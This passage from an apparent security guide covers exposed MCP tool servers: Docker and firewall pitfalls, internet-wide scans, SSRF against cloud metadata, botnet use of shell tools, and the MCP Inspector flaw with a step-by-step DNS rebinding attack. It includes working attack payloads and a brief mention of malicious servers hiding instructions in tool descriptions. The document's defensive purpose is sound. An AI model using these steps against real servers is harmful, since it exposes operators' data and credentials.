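By default, Docker publishes a port on the host's IPv6 addresses as well as its IPv4 addresses, even if the container has only an IPv4 address, because Docker runs a small proxy that passes the connections on. A home router that hides a laptop's IPv4 address from the internet doesn't necessarily hide the laptop's IPv6 address.

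If colleagues need the server, the developer can publish the port on one address of the host machine, such as its address on a company VPN. However, computers on other networks may still be able to reach the port. Docker gives the example of a host with one address on each of two networks and a port published only on the first address. If the host forwards traffic between the networks, a computer on the second network can reach the port by routing its packets to the first address. Publishing to loopback doesn't have this gap, so it is safer to publish there and run a proxy on the host that checks each user's identity before passing requests on.

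**Host networking** gives the container no network namespace of its own, so 0.0.0.0 means every interface on the host machine and 127.0.0.1 means the host's loopback. The `-p` option has no effect in this mode, according to Docker's *Host network driver*. If an operator combines `--network host` with `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000`, Docker warns that it has discarded the published port, and a server listening on 0.0.0.0 is open to the network.

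An image built for ordinary containers is especially likely to cause this, because it has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to work in them. Host networking also lets an attacker who controls the server reach every service that listens only on the host machine's loopback, such as a developer's test database.

Docker Desktop has supported host networking since version 4.34, but the user has to turn it on in the settings.

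### EXPOSE and the list of running containers

Many container files contain a line such as `EXPOSE 8000`. Docker describes it as a kind of documentation, in which the person who builds the image tells the person who runs it which ports to publish. The line doesn't open the port itself. Other containers on the same network can reach any port the server listens on, even if the file leaves the line out.

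`EXPOSE` has a practical effect only if someone starts the container with a capital `-P`. That option publishes every port listed in the image, each on a high-numbered port that Docker picks. If a base image lists a port for debugging, `-P` publishes it too. Docker's *Publishing and exposing ports* suggests `-P` for avoiding port conflicts in development, but naming the one port that clients need is safer.

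The command `docker ps` shows which ports Docker has published. An entry such as `0.0.0.0:8000->8000/tcp` means the port is open on all the host's IPv4 addresses, `127.0.0.1:8000->8000/tcp` means it is open on loopback only, and a bare `8000/tcp` means the image lists the port but nobody has published it. For a container with host networking, the `PORTS` column is empty even if other machines can reach the server. In that case, running `sudo ss -ltnp` on the host lists the listening programs. The most reliable test is to try connecting from another computer.

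### How a published port gets past ufw

An operator may publish port 8000 on all addresses and rely on a firewall to keep strangers out. On Debian and Ubuntu that firewall is often ufw, a simple tool for managing the kernel's packet filter. The command `ufw deny 8000` looks as if it should protect the project server, but it doesn't. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* says that Docker and ufw use the kernel's rules in incompatible ways. For the project server, it works like this:

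1. A packet from outside arrives at the host machine, addressed to port 8000.
2. Docker's rule in the kernel's address-translation table (`nat`) changes the destination to the container's address, such as 172.17.0.2.
3. The packet is now addressed to the container, so the kernel forwards it there instead of delivering it to a program on the host machine.
4. The `ufw deny` rule is in the `INPUT` chain, a list of rules for packets addressed to the host machine itself. The kernel never checks it for this packet.

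The port is open even though the operator sees an active firewall with a rule for that port. On systems that use firewalld instead, such as Fedora, Docker creates a zone for its networks that accepts traffic, and a policy that allows forwarding into that zone from any other. A firewall outside the machine, such as a cloud provider's, still works because it filters packets before Docker's rules can change them.

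Docker creates no firewall rules for containers that use host networking, so their traffic passes through `INPUT` and ufw can block it.

For ordinary containers, Docker provides a chain called `DOCKER-USER`, which the kernel checks before Docker's own filter rules. These commands, adapted from the examples in Docker's guide to iptables, the tool Docker uses by default to write its rules, admit new connections only from one office network:

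```bash
iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i eth0 ! -s 192.0.2.0/24 -j DROP
iptables -I DOCKER-USER -m state --state RELATED,ESTABLISHED -j ACCEPT
```

The first command drops packets that arrive on the external interface from any other address. The second inserts a rule above it that accepts packets belonging to existing connections. Without the second rule, the project server couldn't use a company database outside that network, because the first rule would drop the database's replies.

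Packets reach this chain after address translation, so a rule for a single port has to match the container's port, which may differ from the published one. The two commands cover only IPv4, and their rules are lost on restart unless the operator saves them.

Docker also has a setting that stops it from creating most of its firewall rules, but using it to make ufw work requires replacement rules. Docker warns that without them, containers lose internet access and all their ports become accessible to machines on the local network. Publishing to 127.0.0.1 is much simpler than either approach.

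### What Docker Engine 28 changed

Before Docker version 28, released in February 2025, even a carefully chosen publishing rule didn't always limit access to a container on Linux. Docker (2025) describes how another machine on the same local network could reach a port that nobody had published. In the example, the attacker's machine is 10.0.0.2, the host is 10.0.0.3, and a database in a container at 172.17.0.2 listens on port 3306. The attacker configures their machine to send packets for 172.17.0.2 through 10.0.0.3, then connects to the database directly.

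The attack worked only if the host machine's firewall accepted forwarded packets by default. When Docker itself turned on forwarding, it set that default to "drop", so the machines at risk were mainly those where an administrator or another program had already turned forwarding on. The attack didn't work across the public internet, and Docker Desktop wasn't affected. Docker Engine 28 drops such packets unless the operator has published the port.

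The second problem was that neighbouring machines could reach ports published to 127.0.0.1. A bug report on GitHub describes this happening with a container started with `-p 127.0.0.1:8081:80`. The project server's setting for local use would also have admitted others on the same office or café network. Docker's release notes for version 28.0.0 (2025) list a security fix for this, along with a fix that stops remote machines from connecting directly to a container's address on its published ports.

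Version 28 didn't change what `-p 8000:8000` does, although this exposes far more servers than routing tricks on a local network. Docker left it alone to avoid breaking existing setups, but administrators can change the default address themselves in the file `/etc/docker/daemon.json`:

```json
{
  "ip": "127.0.0.1",
  "default-network-opts": {
    "bridge": {
      "com.docker.network.bridge.host_binding_ipv4": "127.0.0.1"
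    }
  }
}
```

The `ip` line covers Docker's default network, and the rest covers networks that users create later, including those that Compose creates. After Docker restarts, `-p 8000:8000` publishes to loopback, and opening a port to other machines requires naming an address. This is the closest container equivalent of the loopback default that Kraishan recommends for frameworks. These settings don't apply to services in Swarm, Docker's system for running containers on several machines, because Swarm services always listen on all addresses.

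Some installations may still lack the fixes, and `docker version` shows which version a machine has. Docker's *release notes* (2026) list 29.10.1, from 24 November 2026, as the latest. Up-to-date installations can also be exposed, because Docker added options that restore the old behaviour for people who depend on it. For example, a network in `nat-unprotected` mode leaves unpublished ports open to any machine that can route packets to the container.

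### The same choices in Kubernetes

The closest Kubernetes equivalent of a publishing rule is a Service, an object that gives one or more pods a stable address. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, compares the main types. A ClusterIP Service, the default, is reachable only from inside the cluster. A NodePort Service opens a port on the cluster's machines, and a LoadBalancer Service gets an address, often a public one, from the cloud provider. ClusterIP is enough for a tool server whose agents run in the same cluster.

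ClusterIP still leaves the server open to every pod in the cluster. As Loft, a company that sells Kubernetes software, explains, pods accept all traffic until a network policy selects them, and from then on they accept only what a policy permits. This policy lets only pods labelled `assistant`, in the same Kubernetes namespace, connect to the project server:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
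kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: project-server
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: project-server
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
    - from:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: assistant
      ports:
        - port: 8000
```

Some simple network plugins don't enforce network policies, and Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a policy has no effect without a plugin that does. Kubernetes still accepts and stores the policy, so an operator should test it by trying to connect from a pod without the `assistant` label.

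Loopback also works differently here because containers in a pod share a network namespace. The project server can listen on 127.0.0.1 while a second container in its pod accepts outside connections, checks who is calling and forwards permitted requests. Other pods then can't bypass the check by connecting to the project server directly. But if the pod uses the host machine's network, 127.0.0.1 is the host's loopback address, and other programs on the host can connect without passing the check.

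## Scans of tool servers reachable from the internet

Sending a server a request shows whether strangers can reach it, which its source code can't show. Several security companies and researchers have done this across the internet since July 2025. Their counts of reachable tool servers range from 640 to more than 21,000, mostly because they searched in different ways.

### How a scan finds a tool server

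An MCP server can use any port and path, so a scan has to start with a list of candidates. Knostic, a security company, built its list using more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine that indexes responses from internet-connected machines. The filters matched features such as the protocol's name, its event-stream header and links to `/mcp`.

The scanner then sends each candidate an `initialize` request, the handshake that opened every MCP connection before the July 2026 revision. Knostic's script checked that the reply was well formed and carried the right request ID. If the root path didn't respond, it tried `/mcp`, `/api/mcp`, `/sse` and a few others. After a successful handshake, the script sent `tools/list`. Most researchers stop there, because a `tools/call` request could change someone's data or incur charges.

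This method can't find stdio servers or servers on private networks. It also misses most servers that require a login before the handshake, so nearly all the servers it finds are open to some degree.

### Why the counts don't form a trend

Knostic found 1,862 tool servers reachable from the internet in July 2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that Knostic's team checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without credentials. Goldberg concludes that none of the servers were secure. But Knostic had searched for servers that answer a handshake without credentials, so a properly protected server was unlikely to be among the 119.

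In December 2025, the security ratings company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 MCP servers that did not require authorization. Bitsight knows of hundreds of millions of web endpoints, too many to test, so it tried only those with signs of MCP, such as `mcp` in the hostname. According to Cruz in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, the team tested just three paths: `/mcp`, `/sse` and the root. The scan could therefore have missed a server at `/api/mcp`, a path Knostic's script would have tried. Some of the servers were open for good reason, since they served only public documentation. Another let callers delete the pods of a Kubernetes cluster or run commands in them.

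The largest counts come from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses as of 28 April 2026. Other publications attribute a count of "over 21,000" to Censys, which comes from the same dataset eight days later. Censys had started collecting MCP data only on 24 April, so its scanner was probably still finding servers that were already online. Forkast nevertheless presents the two figures as evidence of the protocol's rapid expansion.

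| Search | Result | Unit | Where the researchers looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic, July 2025 | 1,862 | Servers | Shodan results that matched MCP filters |
| Cruz, December 2025 | About 1,000 | Servers without authorization | Preselected candidates, three paths each |
| Censys, 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Services, on 8,758 addresses | Its own internet scan, after four days |
| Censys, 6 May 2026 | Over 21,000 | Servers | The same scan, after twelve days |
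| Padilla, July 2026 | 640 | Servers that completed a handshake | Eleven sources, four runs |

These counts don't show whether MCP use grew, because measuring growth would require the same team to repeat the same search. Plotted together, they would suggest that MCP boomed in the spring of 2026 and collapsed by the summer. Oliveira and Fiser's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* comes closer to measuring growth. Its count is almost three times their earlier one at the security company Trend Micro, though the two are comparable only if they searched the same way both times. Future scans could also miss servers that support only the July 2026 revision, because those servers may not answer `initialize`.

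The count also depends on the unit used. One address in the Censys data hosted 177 services, and 42.6% of all services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other. Registry listings shrink even more when counted by hostname. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX Security reports that 15,465 entries in five registries came down to 5,095 hostnames. Of those hostnames, 2.3% no longer led anywhere, and six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server.

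Censys also sorted the services by the names of their tools. It counted 1,056 with direct database access, which the project server's `query_database` would also provide, and about 90 with a tool named something like `run_command` or `shell_exec`. Censys didn't call any of these tools, so some may not work, and some are probably fakes. One server, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", offered what looked like production API keys on 18 hosts. Censys thinks it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to watch attackers.

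### Padilla's tests of live servers

Padilla went further than the companies by calling the servers' tools. Candidate servers came from public logs of web certificates, two code-hosting sites (GitHub and Hugging Face), two package registries, three MCP directories and three internet-wide search engines, including Censys and Shodan. A program then tried the handshake on each candidate over both Streamable HTTP and the older HTTP+SSE.

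| Run | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July 2026 | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July 2026 | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July 2026 | 4,110 | 296 |

Removing duplicates left 640 servers, and Padilla fully tested 414 of them. The rest rejected the test requests, sent malformed replies or had gone offline.

The testing program, Corvus, has 34 modules. One puts shell characters such as semicolons into a tool's arguments, and another replaces file addresses with paths like `../../etc/passwd`. Corvus gives each finding a confidence score out of 100, and Padilla reviewed by hand every finding that scored 70 or more. This left 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the servers' maintainers, of which 19 were public when the paper appeared.

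One was in `lectorium-corpus-mcp`, which searches a collection of documents. Padilla sent the search text `' OR 1=1 --`, and the reply was much larger than normal. The server had pasted the text into its database query, where it made the search condition true for every row. The project server can expose a whole table without such a bug, because it accepts any SQL by design.

Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tool instances that offer to run shell commands without access controls. One server can have several of these tools, so 687 is not a count of servers. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and argument schemas and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands, so the number that would run any command is unknown. Censys also reports 687, but for services that offer some kind of system control, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

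A stranger who finds a working shell tool has the same access as an attacker who has taken over the server's process. How much damage they can do depends on the container's restrictions, such as the non-root user and the read-only filesystem.

**Disappearing servers.** Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers treat servers like weekend projects and put them online without a security review. That may well be true of many, but the scanner could also have missed some servers that were still running. Between the second and third runs, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the candidate list grew by only 13%, which suggests that results varied with the conditions of each run. A server would also count as gone if it ran on a laptop that was asleep during the scan.

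Servers that Padilla rated critical were more likely to stay online. Only 9 of 41 (22%) disappeared. Padilla suggests that people rely on these servers for real work. The sample is small, but it is evidence against assuming that dangerous servers soon go offline.

### No OAuth is not the same as no credentials

Of the 414 servers tested in this study, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the login system that the MCP specification recommends for servers on a network. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed password-like token, so Padilla overstates the finding by calling these servers "unauthenticated" in the discussion section.

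Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without a credential, but recorded this in only one run.

| | Lacked OAuth | Required no credential |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 380 of 414 | 106 of 464 |
| Share | 91.8% | 23% |
| Basis | Fully tested servers from all four runs | Servers confirmed on 21 July |

The share of servers that a stranger could use was probably above 23%, because Padilla often found tokens that were empty or easy to guess. Neither percentage describes MCP servers in general, because servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error stayed on the candidate list and were never counted as confirmed. The best-protected servers are therefore missing from both columns.

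Padilla blames defaults, as Kraishan does for the servers in the official registry, and wants the software kits to require OAuth unless a developer turns it off. The first version of the MCP specification already had a network transport, as Cruz notes, although part of Padilla's explanation is that MCP was designed mainly for stdio and gained one later. The argument about defaults doesn't depend on when the transport was added, since authorization is still optional.

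Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a worse flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to AI models and MCP servers. When token validation failed, the gateway let the request through with no restrictions, so the token `x` gave full access to its MCP functions. Attackers used the flaw against Wiz's honeypots.

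The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers manage their accounts through AI assistants. According to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), a flaw in the server exposed users' session tokens to an attacker, who got into 56 customer projects. The attacker needed no passwords, because a session token identifies a user who has already logged in.

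### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf. Any tool that fetches web pages is a candidate. `epwforge`, a document-processing server in Padilla's study, had a tool called `fetch_url` that accepted every address. The attack is an ordinary tool call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
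  "params": {
    "name": "fetch_url",
    "arguments": {
      "url": "http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/"
    }
  }
}
```

On Amazon's cloud and several others, a virtual machine can get information about itself from the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, an address that doesn't exist on the public internet. If the operator has given the machine permission to use other cloud services, the metadata service also issues temporary keys for them. It accepts requests because they come from the machine, as requests made through `fetch_url` do.

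To avoid collecting anyone's keys, Padilla measured only how long the tool took to reply. It took 11.9 seconds when given the metadata address and 0.3 seconds when given an address that leads nowhere. Padilla infers that the server could reach the metadata service and that its keys were therefore accessible. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, which already makes the tool unsafe. It is weaker evidence that the keys were accessible, because a metadata service normally answers in milliseconds, so 12 seconds looks more like a connection attempt that hung.

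The same trick works on other private addresses. If the project server had a `fetch_url` tool and a public port, a stranger could use it to fetch `http://172.17.0.3:8000/` from a neighbouring container that publishes no port, and read the reply. The stranger could also reach an internal wiki or an administration page on the company network and, with `--network host`, services that listen only on the host's loopback address. Choosing the right listening address for each of these services wouldn't prevent this, because the request comes from a machine their owners meant to let in. Running the exposed server as a non-root user wouldn't help either, because fetching a page takes no special rights.

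The fix for `epwforge` was a list of approved domains. Searching the URL for forbidden addresses is less reliable, because an innocent-looking domain can point to a private address or redirect to one. On Amazon's cloud, operators can also require version 2 of the metadata service. Callers must then first get a token with a different type of request, which a tool that can only fetch pages can't send. Limiting the container's outbound connections helps protect all of these targets.

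### What attackers look for

GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, ran three kinds of MCP honeypot in the autumn of 2025. Scanners found every honeypot within days but sent no attacks written for MCP.

By the following summer this had changed. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines two weeks of logs from one small web host, for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer service that tracks attacks. The host ran no AI software, but it received valid MCP handshakes at `/mcp` from 49 different addresses. Others tried `/sse`, the usual path of the older transport. Scanners also requested files such as `/.cursor/mcp.json`, where coding assistants keep the addresses of their tool servers and sometimes API keys. Some requests tested for SSRF by asking a made-up `/fetch` page to retrieve data from Google Cloud's metadata service.

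Santander Pelaez takes the 49 addresses as a sign of a broad, distributed scan. Some may have belonged to researchers, since Censys and Padilla also send handshakes, but the searches for credential files are harder to explain as research.

A honeypot that accepted tool calls gives a better idea of what follows a handshake. It ran from May to July 2026, and OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises the results:

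| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Sources that reached the honeypot | About 1,000 |
| Sources that spoke MCP | 596 |
| Sources that exploited the server | 24 |
| Of those 24, looked for credentials | 19 |
| Of those 24, tried to escape the container | 4 |

About 4% of the sources that used the protocol went on to attack. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Somebody later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the account owner's expense.

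Most of these attackers wanted something that was already inside the container. Blocking escapes would have stopped at most four of them from getting further, and on the project server it would have left the database password accessible. One honeypot with 24 attackers is a small sample, but it suggests that an operator should take secrets out of an exposed server before working on preventing escapes.

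### Malware that calls tools

Criminals have also automated the attack. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes malware, which the company first saw in July 2026, that spreads between servers through more than 20 routes. Its highest-priority route is calling `execute_command` on an MCP server. In Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026), researchers ran a sample from the same campaign in a sealed laboratory with a fake MCP server that offered this tool. The malware completed the handshake, listed the tools and called `execute_command` with `id`, a harmless Linux command that prints the current user. It then sent the result to a fake version of its operators' server. The attack used no software flaw, so updating the MCP server would not have prevented it.

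Once in control of a machine, the malware installs itself in places such as `/etc/cron.d`, `/var/tmp` and root's SSH folder. In the corrected container for the project server, the non-root user and read-only filesystem would block those writes, but they wouldn't protect the database. The malware also looks for tools that run database queries, and it contains code for abusing `COPY TO PROGRAM`, a PostgreSQL feature that runs a shell command. If the project server connected to PostgreSQL with an administrator's account, a stranger could send a `COPY TO PROGRAM` statement through `query_database`, and the command would run on the database machine, outside the hardened container. An account that can only read the tables it needs prevents this.

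MCP is still a small part of this malware's activity. Forkast puts MCP's share of the observed exploit traffic at 0.78%, compared with 30.31% for exposed Docker interfaces. For an operator who has left Docker's own interface open to the internet, closing it is the higher priority.

### Scanners that flag almost everything

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how well security scanners made for MCP work. The researchers collected 64,611 distinct servers and got more than 37,288 of them running, using AI agents to repair broken installations. The scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real, and different scanners often disagreed.

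The "risky" label gives an operator almost no information, because 96.89% of servers receive it. Halving that figure would not give the share of servers that are dangerous, since the hand check covered alerts, and a server with ten alerts has a problem if even one of them is real.

Scanners that use AI to read source code also report many vulnerabilities that can't be exploited. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser searched more than 19,000 server repositories this way, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

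Scanners also miss attacks. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One well-known scanner, mcp-scan, detected four, all with hostile instructions in their tool descriptions, which are easy to read without running the server. A clean result from such a scanner is therefore no reason to trust a server from an unknown author.

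These results are also relevant to Padilla's study, because Corvus is a scanner too. Its modules flagged 38 servers for command injection and 29 for SSRF, but Padilla hasn't yet measured how often those flags are wrong. The finding of 68 vulnerabilities is more reliable because Padilla confirmed each one by hand, although nobody else has repeated the checks.

An operator doesn't need a scanner to check whether strangers can use a server. From a computer outside the network and without credentials, the operator can request the server's tool list and then make one harmless tool call. Both requests should fail. Testing only the list isn't enough, because some servers protect the list and the calls differently.

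## The MCP Inspector flaw: web pages that reach local servers

A test from an outside computer can't find a server that listens only on 127.0.0.1, but a web page open in a browser on the same machine may still reach it. In 2025, researchers showed this with the MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing tool servers. While the Inspector was running, visiting a malicious website could give an attacker control of the developer's machine.

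### A debugging tool that started any command

The Inspector has two parts. One is a web page where the developer fills in a tool's arguments and reads the result. The other is a proxy, a small web server that passes the page's requests to the tool server under test. If the tool server uses stdio, the proxy has to start it first, so the page tells the proxy which command to run.

Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector's proxy didn't check who sent the commands it ran. Researchers at the security company Tenable sent it a command that only waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. It would have run any other program too, with the developer's permissions. Hardening the project server's container wouldn't have helped, because the proxy normally runs outside it, on the developer's machine.

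Tenable counted more than 38,000 weekly downloads of the Inspector. Some developers may not have known they were running it, because the `mcp dev` command in the Python SDK's quick-start guide launches it automatically.

According to Lumelsky's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (2025), another researcher first reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo, reported it on 18 April. CIRCL's copy of the official advisory, *ghsa-7f8r-222p-6f5g* (2025), credits the discovery to Rémy Marot of Tenable, who was probably the first to report it. The advisory came out on 13 June, 79 days after the first report, and named 0.14.1 as the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10.

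The simplest attack didn't need a browser, because the proxy listened on every network interface and anyone on the same network could send it a command. This wasn't obvious from the startup message, which gave the address 127.0.0.1 for the web page but only a port number for the proxy.

### Cross-site requests

A browser separates sites by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port, such as `http://127.0.0.1:6274`. A script can read replies from its own origin. It can also send some requests to other origins, but the browser hides the replies unless the other server allows the script's origin to read them. The rules for giving this permission are called CORS.

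In a cross-site request forgery, the attacker only needs the request to reach the server. A script on the attacker's page sends a request to 127.0.0.1, the browser delivers it, and the local server acts on it. The Inspector's proxy started commands in response to a plain GET request, the type browsers use to load pages and images.

A stricter CORS setting on the proxy would have hidden the reply from the web page, but the command would still have run, because browsers normally send a plain GET request without asking for permission first. Tenable attributes the attack to the proxy's actual setting, which gave permission to every site.

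Most tool servers are harder to attack this way. A `tools/call` request is a POST request with a JSON body, and before sending one to another origin, a browser checks whether the server allows it. If the project server doesn't, the browser never sends the call. A script can avoid this check by labelling the body as plain text, but the Python kit rejects any POST request that isn't labelled as JSON, according to Model Context Protocol's *transport_security*. A wildcard CORS rule, one of the patterns in Kraishan's census, removes this protection by allowing every site.

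### The address 0.0.0.0

A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every network interface. Linux and macOS also treat a connection to 0.0.0.0 as a connection to the machine itself, even though it isn't a proper destination address. Chrome had begun to restrict requests from public websites to 127.0.0.1, but a script could get around the restriction by using 0.0.0.0 instead.

Oligo drew attention to the 0.0.0.0 flaw in 2024. Lumelsky describes it as 19 years old and reported in June 2025 that Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, still had it. Lumelsky's demonstration against the Inspector sent the cross-site request to 0.0.0.0, which helps an attacker get past a browser's filter. Tenable's example used 127.0.0.1, so the Inspector was vulnerable even without this trick.

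### DNS rebinding, step by step

In both of those attacks, the browser treats the page and the local server as different origins. DNS rebinding makes it treat them as the same origin. Suppose the project server uses Streamable HTTP, listens on 127.0.0.1 port 8000 and doesn't check who sends a request.

1. The developer opens a page at `http://attacker.example:8000`. The browser looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS) and gets the public address of the attacker's server.
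2. The browser loads the page and its script from that server. The script's origin is now `http://attacker.example:8000`.
3. The attacker changes the DNS record so that `attacker.example` points to 127.0.0.1.
4. The script sends another request to `attacker.example`. The browser looks up the name again, gets the new address and connects to port 8000 on the developer's own machine.
5. The scheme, name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the project server as part of the attacker's site. It doesn't ask the server for permission, and it lets the script read the reply.
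6. The script requests the tool list, calls `query_database` and sends the customer table to the attacker.

Tenable notes that success depends on the victim's browser and operating system.

Listening only on 127.0.0.1 doesn't prevent this, because that address accepts connections from the same machine, and the browser runs there. The connection that reaches the project server in step 4 looks like one from the coding assistant. Publishing a container's port to 127.0.0.1 has the same weakness. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't help either, because the attacker's script arrived through ordinary browsing.

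### What the Host and Origin headers reveal

The request in step 6 still contains the attacker's domain name:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: attacker.example:8000
Origin: http://attacker.example:8000
```

The `Host` header names the site in the URL the browser requested, and `Origin` names the site whose script sent the request. The browser sets both, and a script can't change them. A request from the coding assistant would have `Host: 127.0.0.1:8000` and usually no `Origin`, because ordinary programs don't send that header. The project server can therefore block the attack by rejecting any request with a `Host` or `Origin` that isn't on its list of allowed values.

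| Route to the server | `Host` | `Origin` | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection from another machine | Anything the attacker chooses | Anything, or missing | The listening address or authentication |
| Cross-site request to 127.0.0.1 | `127.0.0.1:8000`, which looks correct | The attacker's site, or missing on some GET requests | The `Origin` check, if the header is there |
| Cross-site request to 0.0.0.0 | `0.0.0.0:8000` | The attacker's site, or missing on some GET requests | The `Host` check |
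| DNS rebinding | The attacker's domain name | The attacker's site on POST requests, usually missing on GET | The `Host` check, and the `Origin` check for POST |

A server can't refuse every request without an `Origin` header, because that would also block its ordinary clients. Checking both headers is safer than relying on one.

### What the Inspector's fix added

Since version 0.14.1, the Inspector creates a random session token each time it starts, and the proxy refuses requests without it. The proxy also listens only on 127.0.0.1 by default. Lumelsky adds that the proxy checks the `Host` and `Origin` headers, and says the `Origin` check stops the browser attacks completely.

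The token probably protects against cross-site requests better than the header checks do, because browsers leave `Origin` out of some of those requests. But it isn't enough against DNS rebinding, because the current Inspector writes the token into its web page on every load, according to Model Context Protocol's *Web client*. After a successful rebinding, a script could read that page and copy the token, so the header checks are still necessary.

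The token also doesn't protect an Inspector that other machines can reach. The official container image runs as a non-root user (UID 1000) and listens on 0.0.0.0, as a server in a container normally must. If a developer starts it with `-p 6274:6274`, anyone on the network can load the page, get the token and start programs in the container. The Model Context Protocol documentation therefore tells users to prefix every published port with `127.0.0.1:`.

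Outside a container, the Inspector now listens on all interfaces only if the user sets `DANGEROUSLY_BIND_ALL_INTERFACES=true`. Users can't turn off its origin check. If a developer publishes the Inspector on port 8080 instead of 6274, the browser's origin becomes `http://localhost:8080`, and connections fail with error 403 until the developer adds that origin to the allowed list.

### The rule in the specification and the defaults in the software kits

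The Model Context Protocol specification has three rules on this for servers that use Streamable HTTP:

- A server MUST check the `Origin` header on every incoming connection. If the header is present and invalid, the server MUST respond with HTTP error 403.
- A server running locally SHOULD listen only on 127.0.0.1, not on all network interfaces.
- A server SHOULD require authentication for all connections.

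None of these rules mentions `Host`. For the current transport, checking `Origin` is enough to stop the attack in the walk-through, because clients send every message as a POST request and browsers include `Origin` on those.

The official software kits were slow to apply the rule by default. Before version 1.23.0, the Python kit checked both headers only if developers turned the protection on. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) describes the same problem in the TypeScript kit, and OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describes it in the Go kit. The Java kit had no check, which Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* calls a violation of the specification. Some frameworks built on that kit added their own checks.

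| Library | Before the fix | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Official Python kit | Protection available but off by default | 1.23.0 |
| Official TypeScript kit | Protection available but off by default | 1.24.0 |
| Official Go kit | Protection off by default | 1.4.0 |
| Official Java kit | No `Origin` check | 1.0.0 |
| Another Go library, CVE-2026-81092 | No `Host` check | 0.56.0 |

These flaws affect HTTP servers that don't require authentication. A web page doesn't have the access token that a protected server requires, so the server rejects its requests with an error even after DNS rebinding.

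INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* explains that the fix in the last row makes the library reject a request over loopback if its `Host` header isn't a loopback name. This check probably doesn't run for requests to a container's published port, because they normally don't reach the container over loopback.

### How a container can switch off the Python kit's protection

The Python kit has a similar problem, and this one is documented. GitLab's copy of the advisory says that since version 1.23.0 the protection has turned on automatically when the developer sets the `host` parameter to `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`. A server in a container usually can't use either address, so its developer is likely to set `host="0.0.0.0"`.

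Model Context Protocol's *Deploy & scale*, part of the kit's current documentation, confirms that setting `host` to a value other than localhost stops the automatic protection from starting and doesn't add that name to the allowed list. The server then accepts every `Host` and `Origin`.

Suppose the developer does this with the project server and starts its container with `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000`. Other machines can't connect, and `docker ps` shows the port published only on loopback. But a web page that rebinds its domain name to 127.0.0.1 can still send a request to that port. Docker forwards the request, and the server answers it. Running the same program directly on the laptop with its default settings would have been safer against this attack.

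The solution is to list the names that real clients use:

```python
from mcp.server import MCPServer
from mcp.server.transport_security import TransportSecuritySettings

mcp = MCPServer("project-server")
# The tools go here.

security = TransportSecuritySettings(
    allowed_hosts=["127.0.0.1:*", "localhost:*", "project-server:*"],
)
app = mcp.streamable_http_app(transport_security=security)
```

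The `:*` allows any port, so the published port can differ from the one inside the container. The third name is for clients in other containers that connect to `http://project-server:8000`. The list of allowed origins stays empty because no browser needs to use this server, so the kit rejects any request that has an `Origin` header.

The developer can then start the app with a separate web server program, such as uvicorn, and set it to listen on 0.0.0.0. The kit doesn't check the real listening address, so its automatic protection stays on if the developer gives 0.0.0.0 only to uvicorn and leaves the kit's own `host` setting unchanged. The kit then accepts only localhost names, and clients in other containers get an error.

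That error is hard to recognise because the client reports only a general connection problem. A server with the wrong list answers every request with "421 Misdirected Request" and logs the rejected name.

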